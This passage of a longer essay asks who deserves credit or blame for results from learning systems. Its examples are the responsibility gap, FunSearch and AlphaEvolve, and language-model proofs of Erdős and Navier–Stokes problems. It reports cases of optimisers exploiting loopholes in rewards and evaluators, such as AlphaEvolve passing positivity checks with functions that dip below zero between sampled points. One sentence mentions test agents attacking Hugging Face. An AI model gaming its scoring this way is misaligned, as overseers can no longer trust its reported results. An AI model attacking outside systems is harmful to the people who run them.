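The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in a 2004 paper called *The Responsibility Gap*. He started from the common view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew enough about what was happening and had enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do when used correctly, and so takes the blame if it does something else, unless the operator ignored the instructions. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, and Matthias argued that its makers and operators are in principle unable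 to predict what it will do. It would therefore be unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine is not the sort of thing we can blame. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody was responsible for some of the harm they did.

The fusion controller only partly fits this description. It learned in a simulator, and the network did not change once it was running on TCV, so the designers could have studied it for as long as they liked before connecting it. They would have seen which coils it used, but only someone who knew the machine could have explained why this mattered.

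Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, concluding that it would be wrong to use them if nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini had tried to close the gap in 2006 by pointing out that courts can already make some people pay for damage without having to show that they were morally at fault. A company that profits from a dangerous activity, for example, may have to compensate its victims even if it took every reasonable care. This would work well for a broken coil, which has a price, but less well for a death, because the victim's family may want somebody to be guilty. John Danaher has called the lack of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap".

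Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that people, not the technology, create any gap in responsibility, because they decide how to test a machine, when to release it and who must answer for it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about military robots, suggested that a person of sufficient standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did. When agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that they were probably its own and took charge of containing them, though neither action establishes who was to blame.

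Accepting responsibility in advance is useful because it makes clear whom to approach after an accident, but it does not establish that the person did anything wrong. Agreeing to answer for the fusion controller would not have taught a volunteer anything more about the coils.

### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Matthias's argument depends on what counts as foreseeing a result. DeepMind's designers did not foresee that their controller would strain the machine through those particular coils. But researchers had known since at least Sims's work in the early 1990s that optimisation programs exploit whatever their objectives leave out. Anyone who writes a reward today can expect it to contain loopholes without knowing what they will be.

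Someone who has just found one loophole may still miss the next. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that standing still would not raise the score. The new creatures also surprised him. They had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

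Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in a reward, though one might be tempted to blame its designer. They conclude that developers should keep testing an objective and never fully trust it. Since nobody can write a perfect reward, failing to write one is not careless. But a designer who connects an untested controller to an expensive machine is harder to excuse when loopholes are expected, because she had reason to look for trouble.

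Courts have long dealt with the same distinction. In the Scottish case of *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, the English Court of Appeal found the employer not liable. A cover had slipped into a vat of molten liquid, and an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. The court treated this as a different kind of accident from a splash, the only foreseeable danger.

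The two cases show that whether a kind of result is foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Designers can nearly always foresee that the controller will do something unexpected, but that is too vague to act on. They could have acted on the knowledge that it would use these coils and overstrain the structure, but they did not have it. A useful description lies in between, for example that the controller may use any part it can reach in ways that human operators avoid. That would give designers a reason to ask the operators what they avoid.

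How much precaution is reasonable also depends on the risk. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden B is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose that repairing a tokamak would cost €1 million and that the chance of breaking it is 1%. Any precaution that costs less than €10,000 is then worth taking. A meeting with the machine's engineers would qualify even if the chance were only 0.2%, but a year of extra testing might not qualify even at 1%. Deciding on expensive precautions requires a reasonable estimate of P, which the collections of anecdotes can't provide.

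By this standard, Riedmiller's team deserves little blame. They worked closely with the physicists, ran short experiments and changed the controller as soon as they learned of the problem. A second team that made the same mistake after hearing his account would have less excuse.

Designers can deserve blame for a loophole that they foresaw only in general terms, because they can be at fault for not thinking to check for it. But to get credit for having an idea, they must have had it themselves. AlphaGo's designers hoped for strong moves that people had not considered, but they did not think of Move 37, so they do not get credit for having that idea. They can still take credit for building a program likely to find good ideas, just as designers can take the blame for running a program without suitable checks.

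## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models inside an evolutionary search

The fusion controller learned from a simulator, and AlphaGo learned from Go games. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind programs, use a language model to write their candidates, so anything in the model's training text might end up in the result. In 2023 FunSearch found a larger "cap set" in eight dimensions than any previously known. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, where the standard method needed 49. DeepMind's publications on both programs show much of what people supplied.

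### Cap sets and priority functions

A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings that use only the digits 0, 1 and 2. No three different strings in the collection may have digits that are, in every position, either all the same or all different. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 all differ in both positions. Four strings is the maximum for n = 2. The card game Set uses the same rule with n = 4, where the maximum is 20. Mathematicians know the maximum only up to n = 6.

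*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch looked for large cap sets. The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the string with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete the forbidden pattern. FunSearch had to write the function that assigns the priorities.

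The first function gave every string the same priority. If ties go to the string that comes first in numerical order, the program accepts exactly the strings that contain no 2. For n = 2 it accepts 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is the best possible result, but for n = 8 it gives only 2^8 = 256 strings, about half the known record.

### How FunSearch rewrote the function

FunSearch stores every working priority function with its score. It picks two of them, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt for the language model. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then adds the header of version 2 for the model to complete. The evaluator uses version 2 to build a cap set and counts the strings in the set. It then stores the function, unless the function crashed, ran too long or gave an invalid answer.

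FunSearch divides the functions among "islands" that evolve independently, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from one of the remaining islands.

The model, Codey, had learned from a large body of computer code, but the researchers did not train it further on their problem. They chose a fast model over a better, slower one and sampled it about a million times. They thought it used little knowledge of the problem and served mainly as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

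The language model supplies the mutations. Thompson could flip bits at random because any string of bits described a circuit, but a random change to a line of code usually breaks it. Earlier researchers who evolved programs had to design the permitted changes by hand for each problem. A language model has learned what sensible changes look like from code that people wrote for other purposes. Those programmers contributed to the result, although most of them probably knew nothing about cap sets.

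### A cap set of 512 strings

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 strings until FunSearch found one with 512. The earlier record came from combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way, a method nobody had given FunSearch. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

FunSearch produced a function, not just a list of 512 strings, so the researchers could read it. Among other things, the function checked whether a string had the same digit in a position and in the matching position counted from the other end. The researchers simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction and found that it shared some properties with the Hill cap, a known cap set of 112 strings that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

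Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best-known result shows the discovery was new and not retrieved from the training text. The argument is right about the cap set itself but less conclusive about the ideas behind it. The resemblance to the Hill cap might come from the mathematics, or partly from something the model had read.

### A symmetry in the code

A harder question is how fast the maximum grows as n increases. It grows roughly like C^n for some constant C, and a cap set of m strings in n dimensions proves that C is at least m^(1/n). The new cap set gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians had already proved.

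The researchers therefore turned to "admissible sets", roughly, recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. The first target was a set of 12-digit strings with seven non-zero digits each. A full-size set has 792 strings, one for each way of placing the seven non-zero digits. About 60% of runs found a full-size set, which raised the lower bound on C to 2.2184.

When the researchers read the winning function, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the admissible set and found a symmetry they had not asked for: rotating the digits within any group left the set as a whole unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this symmetry. This shrank the search space enough for them to try longer strings. With 15 digits, the bound rose to about 2.2195. With 24 digits, an incomplete set of 237,984 strings raised it to 2.2202.

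About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had narrowed the search. They got the idea from the program's code, so they don't necessarily deserve four-fifths of the credit. But FunSearch had no way to notice the symmetry or restrict its own search to it. Krenn's group had similarly drawn a general method from one of Melvin's experiments, though they extended it mostly by hand. The best known upper bound on C is 2.756, so the true value could be much higher than 2.2202.

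Readable code also helped with a practical problem, packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On one standard set of tests, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 5.37%, and a rule that FunSearch evolved from it exceeded that minimum by 3.11%. The new rule generally chooses the tightest bin only if the item would nearly fill it, which avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

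### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is FunSearch's successor. FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines. It also uses stronger language models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

Its best-known result concerns matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) and adding and subtracting the products. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method both to multiply the matrices of blocks and to multiply the blocks themselves takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

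Any scheme of this kind is a table of coefficients. Each multiplication needs 16 coefficients for the first matrix, 16 for the second and 16 to determine how the product enters the answer, so 48 multiplications need 2,304. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts with random coefficients and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error, and AlphaEvolve evolved that program rather than the coefficients themselves. The evaluator ran each version from several random starts and scored it on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that number.

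Novikov and colleagues give an example in which 15 mutations transformed the starting program. The evolved version adds random noise, penalises large coefficients and sometimes replaces coefficients with random values, a step labelled "hallucination" in the code. It also pulls the coefficients towards whole numbers and halves, partly because the researchers had asked for near-whole coefficients in their instructions to the model. The scheme with 48 multiplications uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but the starting program already used them.

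People wrote a program that evolved another program, which then found the coefficients of the scheme. They had chosen the target, the representation and the kind of number, and they knew that 48 would be a record. They did not foresee the scheme's details, but it was the sort of thing they were looking for.

### Which earlier schemes count

DeepMind presented the result as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. Whether this is true depends on which other schemes count. In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd had used the identity

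a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so we can compute each once and reuse it. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the rows need eight multiplications, the columns need eight, and each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two more, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

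These schemes depend on commutativity, the rule that a product is the same in either order. Expanding the bracketed product gives b₂a₂, but the identity needs a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrices, so Winograd's trick fails if the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's method never swaps the order, so it also works on blocks within blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but exclude them because they don't work recursively. This is reasonable, since recursion is the main reason to care about saving one multiplication. When a scheme is applied recursively, the work for large n × n matrices grows like n^2.807 with 49 multiplications and n^2.792 with 48.

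In 2022, a DeepMind program also found a recursive scheme with 47 multiplications, but that scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

The strongest rival claim comes from Igor Kaporin. In November 2024, six months before DeepMind's announcement, he published a paper on finding complex-valued schemes by a conventional numerical method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that he had announced a similar result. If so, AlphaEvolve was not the first to reach 48 multiplications, though its scheme was probably not copied from his. Dumas and colleagues cite February 2026 work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, according to which the two schemes are not versions of each other and Kaporin's requires complex numbers.

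AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme can be rewritten without complex numbers. For any invertible matrix V, the product AB equals (AV)(V⁻¹B), so a change of this kind alters a scheme's coefficients but not its number of multiplications. Within weeks of the announcement, Dumas and colleagues found such a change that removed the complex numbers. They used a symmetry in the scheme, whose 48 products form one group of 16 and another of 32. The symmetry generates each group from a single product, so they had to check only two products and four symmetry operations instead of all 2,304 coefficients. As with the cap sets, people found a structure in the program's output and used it to get a better result.

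| Scheme | Multiplications | Where it works | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Entries that commute | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Everywhere | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Entries that commute | No |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Nearly everywhere except where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |

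The scheme's practical value is still doubtful. The version without complex numbers needs 315 additions and simple scalings to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, compared with 198 additions for Strassen's original method applied twice. Dumas and colleagues have a variant with much less overhead for large matrices, but they describe their work as a first step towards showing that the scheme is practical.

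### What the language model and the evolution each contribute

One way to divide the credit among the parts of these programs is to remove or replace a part and see how the results change. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results did not depend much on which language model it used, provided the model had been trained on enough code, and that a larger model brought no benefit. This fits their view that the model supplies sensible variations, while the evaluator and the selection are mainly responsible for the results. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, did better as its language model improved.

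To test the evolutionary loop, AlphaEvolve's designers had the language model start from the same initial program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes. The results were worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and a geometrical problem about packing spheres. Results also got worse when they removed the background information from the requests or used only a small model.

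These tests show that the loop matters and that a good model helps, but every version included a language model, so they can't show how much the model adds to a search without one. FunSearch's designers did compare it with conventional methods of evolving programs, and concluded that the language model avoids some of the older method's problems, particularly the need to design mutations by hand. Luck also complicates such comparisons. If only four runs in 140 succeed, someone who tries each version ten times will probably see no success with either.

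### Sixty-seven problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These are good results, but the researchers chose the problems, and all of them had solutions that could be scored automatically, as AlphaEvolve requires.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, covers 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. The four, including Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, found that good expert advice in the instructions nearly always led to much better results. A success rate from this study therefore measures AlphaEvolve together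 with the people using it.

The mathematicians also had to guard against loopholes. Some problems require a function that is positive everywhere, which a computer can check only at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could then score well with a function that dipped below zero between those points, so the mathematicians had to make such evaluators stricter before they could trust the scores.

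One of the problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is 2,112. The researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for grids of every size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 2025 = 45². It found the best construction for all the perfect squares, but its construction for other sizes, which did not affect the score, was only sometimes the best.

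In some runs, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that produced the right tiling directly. In others, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, it stumbled on a tiling that worked without identifying the principle behind it. Even the better runs only show how to manage with 2,112 tiles. Showing that nobody can use fewer requires a proof, which AlphaEvolve's scoring does not provide. (Language models that write proofs are a separate development.)

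### Which records have lasted

Several of AlphaEvolve's records did not last long. One was for an exponent that measures how large the set of differences between two sets of whole numbers can be when their set of sums is small. AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from 1.1446 to 1.1584. Within weeks, Robert Gerbicz raised it to about 1.1730 with an explicit construction, a bigger gain than AlphaEvolve's, and Fan Zheng then improved it slightly. AlphaEvolve had usefully shown that the old record was easy to beat, but its own record was not close to the limit either.

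Paul Erdős asked how evenly one can spread out the differences between two halves of the numbers from 1 to 2n. AlphaEvolve slightly lowered the best upper bound on the relevant constant, from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In early 2026 a program called TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. Unlike AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover continues to train its language model on the problem during the search.

The figure of 48 multiplications has held up better. When Dumas and colleagues revised their paper in July 2026, they still reported no lower count for recursive schemes, outside arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

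Other researchers could not at first check AlphaEvolve by running it. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* quotes Mario Krenn, Melvin's author, calling DeepMind's paper "quite spectacular", but reports that the company had not made the program available to outsiders. Programmers responded by writing open versions, including OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, both cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026).

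*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a search built on OpenEvolve. The problem is to fill a table with 0s and as many 1s as possible, so that no s rows and t columns cross only at 1s, where s and t are fixed in advance. In a 3 × 3 table with s and t both equal to 2, the maximum is six 1s, reached for example by putting the 0s on the diagonal. Like the cap set problem, this one suits an evolutionary search because a computer can check a table quickly and each additional 1 is a measurable improvement.

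## Language models credited with new mathematics and science

AlphaEvolve can improve a packing or a table of coefficients step by step because an evaluator scores every attempt. Most open problems in mathematics require a proof, and a partial proof has no obvious score. In 2026, general-purpose language models nevertheless settled a number of open conjectures, some of them famous. These models had learned from a large share of the published literature, which makes it harder to tell how much of a proof was new.

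A language model may reproduce a proof that was in its training text. The answer was then supplied in advance, like the phrase in Dawkins's weasel program, although no programmer typed it in and nobody can easily point to where the model stores it. The designers may still be astonished, because they have not read all the training text. Krenn's surprise when Melvin exceeded his limit of nine dimensions was good evidence that the search had added something. Surprise at an AI company is much weaker evidence, since the proof may have appeared in a journal decades ago. Asking whether a result was programmed into a language model therefore also involves asking whether it was in the training data and, if the model can search the web, whether it was online.

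### Ten problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website called Erdős Problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers that were already published.

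The mathematician Mark Sellke had described the find more carefully before Weil's post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes him as saying that the ten problems were "listed as open", which was true. But the list recorded only what Bloom knew. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reports that it contains 1,103 problems, too many for one person to follow the literature on all of them. Finding the papers was useful work, but the credit for the solutions belongs to the people who wrote the papers.

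In January 2026 OpenAI and another company, Harmonic, said their systems had solved an Erdős problem. TechSpot later reported that some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

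Bloom made an exception for three famous problems. One is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about this number. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove it, said he was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

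### Problem 1196 and a random walk

Problem 1196 is a good case to examine closely because the people who studied its solution recorded who and what had contributed to it.

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes are one example, and the numbers from 101 to 200 are another. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. For the primes the total is about 1.64, and Erdős conjectured that no primitive set has a larger total. Jared Lichtman proved this after working on it for four years (Quanta Magazine, 2022).

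In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the largest possible total falls towards 1 as x grows. The limit cannot be lower, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose total approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman had lowered the upper bound to about 1.399.

The new proof, in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), uses a random walk. The walk starts at some number and repeatedly divides by a randomly chosen factor until it reaches 1. Every number it visits divides all the earlier ones, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk could visit each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a), the conjecture would follow.

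The difficulty is choosing the factors. The von Mangoldt function Λ(q), a standard tool of number theory, equals log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding it up over all the factors of n gives log n, so

Λ(q)/log n

can serve as the probability of dividing n by q. From 12, for instance, the walk divides by 2 with probability log 2/log 12, or about 0.28, by 4 with the same probability, and by 3 with probability 0.44.

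Alexeev and colleagues start walks from many numbers at once. They weight each starting point so that the total weight passing through every number n between x and some very large limit is exactly 1/(n log n). None of the weights is negative, and they add up to about 1. Every walk that starts at x or above drops below x exactly once, so the total weight equals the weight that lands on numbers below x. Each such number n receives at most about 1/(n log x), and these bounds add up to about 1 because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x is about log x.

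Earlier proofs had in effect used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. Used alone, this walk gives a bound of about 1.78. Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, wrote in a blog post with the same title that the older walk tends to select numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than expected, and that the von Mangoldt walk removes this bias (Tao, 2026).

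### Who supplied which step

Liam Price, another co-author, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and 30 more to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Alexeev and colleagues call this an autonomous run and link to the transcript. A similar run proved another 1966 conjecture, about long sequences in which each number divides the next.

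The model's proof differed slightly in form from the description above. Tao says the AI-assisted proofs uncovered the key innovation, though not in the paper's notation and framework. The paper's authors worked out the general method and wrote the final proofs. For their new proof of Lichtman's theorem, people supplied the walk and suggested two of the estimates, and GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the rest. Tao conjectured that a slightly different weight would balance the walk exactly. George Lowther proved that such a weight existed, and Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found a formula for it. The authors also took five of the paper's remarks from GPT's suggestions and discarded several others.

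Math Inc., an AI company, used its program Gauss to translate a version of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Erdős Problems now lists the conjecture as proved, with the proof verified in Lean, and credits "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)".

The proof combines established ideas, including the von Mangoldt function and the strategy of testing a set against random chains, which the mathematician Lubell had used for a related problem in 1966, the year of the conjecture. Specialists had not combined them in this way, although one specialist, Lichtman, had worked on primitive sets for years. The combination also settled three more open conjectures, with varying amounts of help from AI, and gave shorter proofs of known theorems. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another Erdős problem.

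The proof combined known ideas, and combining them was itself a good new idea, as it often is when people do it, so it would be wrong to call this retrieval.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure how often language models succeed, which a single success cannot show, by fixing the problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that a person could expect to publish in a high-level journal for settling. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models had no human help or internet access, but could use a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

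OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Further attempts suggest that the difference of two was not luck. Astra settled the same two conjectures in all six attempts on one and all four on the other. All ten attempts cost less than $300. In the further attempts, some with larger budgets, it settled three more conjectures. Together the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two conjectures settled in it.

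Two of the results contradicted what Erdős had expected. Colouring a network means giving each point a colour so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part needed only two after very few links were removed. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of links removed grows slowly enough with the size of the part.

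The other, one of the three that went over budget, concerned a question that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The question is about sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The smallest fraction anyone had achieved was about 0.22. Astra showed that this fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found that version more natural.

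By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 open problems, according to Epoch AI's web page on the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that used a stronger model than Astra.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI had announced its most famous result with that stronger model on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid initially at rest, which forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time, although the fluid's total energy stays finite. A breakdown under such a force counts as an answer to the official problem.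 The proof does not settle whether a flow can break down with no outside force.

About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem together and had a proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars. People gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to show that they can break down. After a smaller group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also used another program to collect the groups' best insights and pass them on. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

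That copy presumably included work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had shown how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. Their method had one defect: the combined force was not smooth. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two men the heroes of the story. Much of the strategy was already known, and the agents appear to have supplied the missing step that turned a partial result into a solution.

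There is also a dispute over unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on the same family of problems. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later connected the rumour with the pair's work. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem with a force. It concedes that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models, but thinks this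 unlikely.

Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), describes the issue as whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. This also matters for credit, because even if a literature search shows that nobody had published an idea, somebody may have typed it into a chatbot. Even the rumour of a solution may have helped, since hearing that a problem has been solved gives people a reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

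OpenAI has published the Lean files, so anyone can run the check, and has said it does not intend to claim the prize. A successful check means that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem, and understanding why the proof works takes longer.

### The 722 manuscripts and an enzyme

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reported. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without might contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as theorems yet. Judging the model's reliability would also require knowing how many problems it attempted. The release settled many of Bloom's 68 conjectures, which he had chosen before anyone knew which ones the model could solve.

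In August, OpenAI had followed a slower procedure for ten results from its Astra model. People turned the model's reasoning into papers, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean. None of the results had been peer-reviewed when Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* described them.

Credit is harder to trace in laboratory science, which has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. If the group is right, it supplied the question and at least some of the evidence, and Claude can be credited only with what it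 added to those findings. The best evidence would be a complete record of the exchanges between the researchers and the model.

### Do trained models only interpolate?

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of surprises that trained models can do more than interpolate, or fill the gaps between their training examples, at least when they learn from rewards. Sceptics often say that interpolation is all a trained model can do. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) give a more mathematical reply to the sceptics in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*.

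They use a geometric definition, in which each example is a point whose coordinates are its measurements, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. A new input is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the examples, which on a flat page is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Anything outside the hull is an extrapolation.

With a single measurement, a new point is outside only if it is larger or smaller than every example. With many, it is outside if any weighted sum of its measurements is more extreme than the same sum for every example. There are so many possible sums that a new input is nearly always extreme on one of them. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed to make interpolation likely grows roughly as

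2^(d/2)/d.

At d = 100 this is about 10^13, and at d = 200 it is about 6 × 10^27.

Real pictures behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each picture. When they used 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, lay within the hull of the training pictures. When they used 30, only 1% did. The same problem arises even when the data vary in only one way, as points on a curve do, if the curve bends through enough dimensions.

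The theorem refutes the claim that models work only inside the hull of their data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation. But this definition also counts recognising a cat in a new photograph as extrapolation, and nobody would call that a discovery. How far outside the hull an input lies also matters. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the geometric terms are a poor guide to how well a model will generalise.

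The definition fits proofs even less well, because it is unclear what the average of two proofs would be, whereas two pictures do have an average. Sceptics who say that language models interpolate probably mean that the models rearrange published ideas.

The results of 2026 refute the strongest form of that view, that a language model cannot prove anything people have not already proved. *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls them an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. They do not refute the weaker claim that models recombine published ideas. But specialists had missed the recombination that solved problem 1196, and much of what human mathematicians do is also recombination. Unless sceptics say in advance which theorems cannot be proved by recombination, no result could count against their claim. The remark that an answer was programmed in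 because it was reachable has the same weakness.

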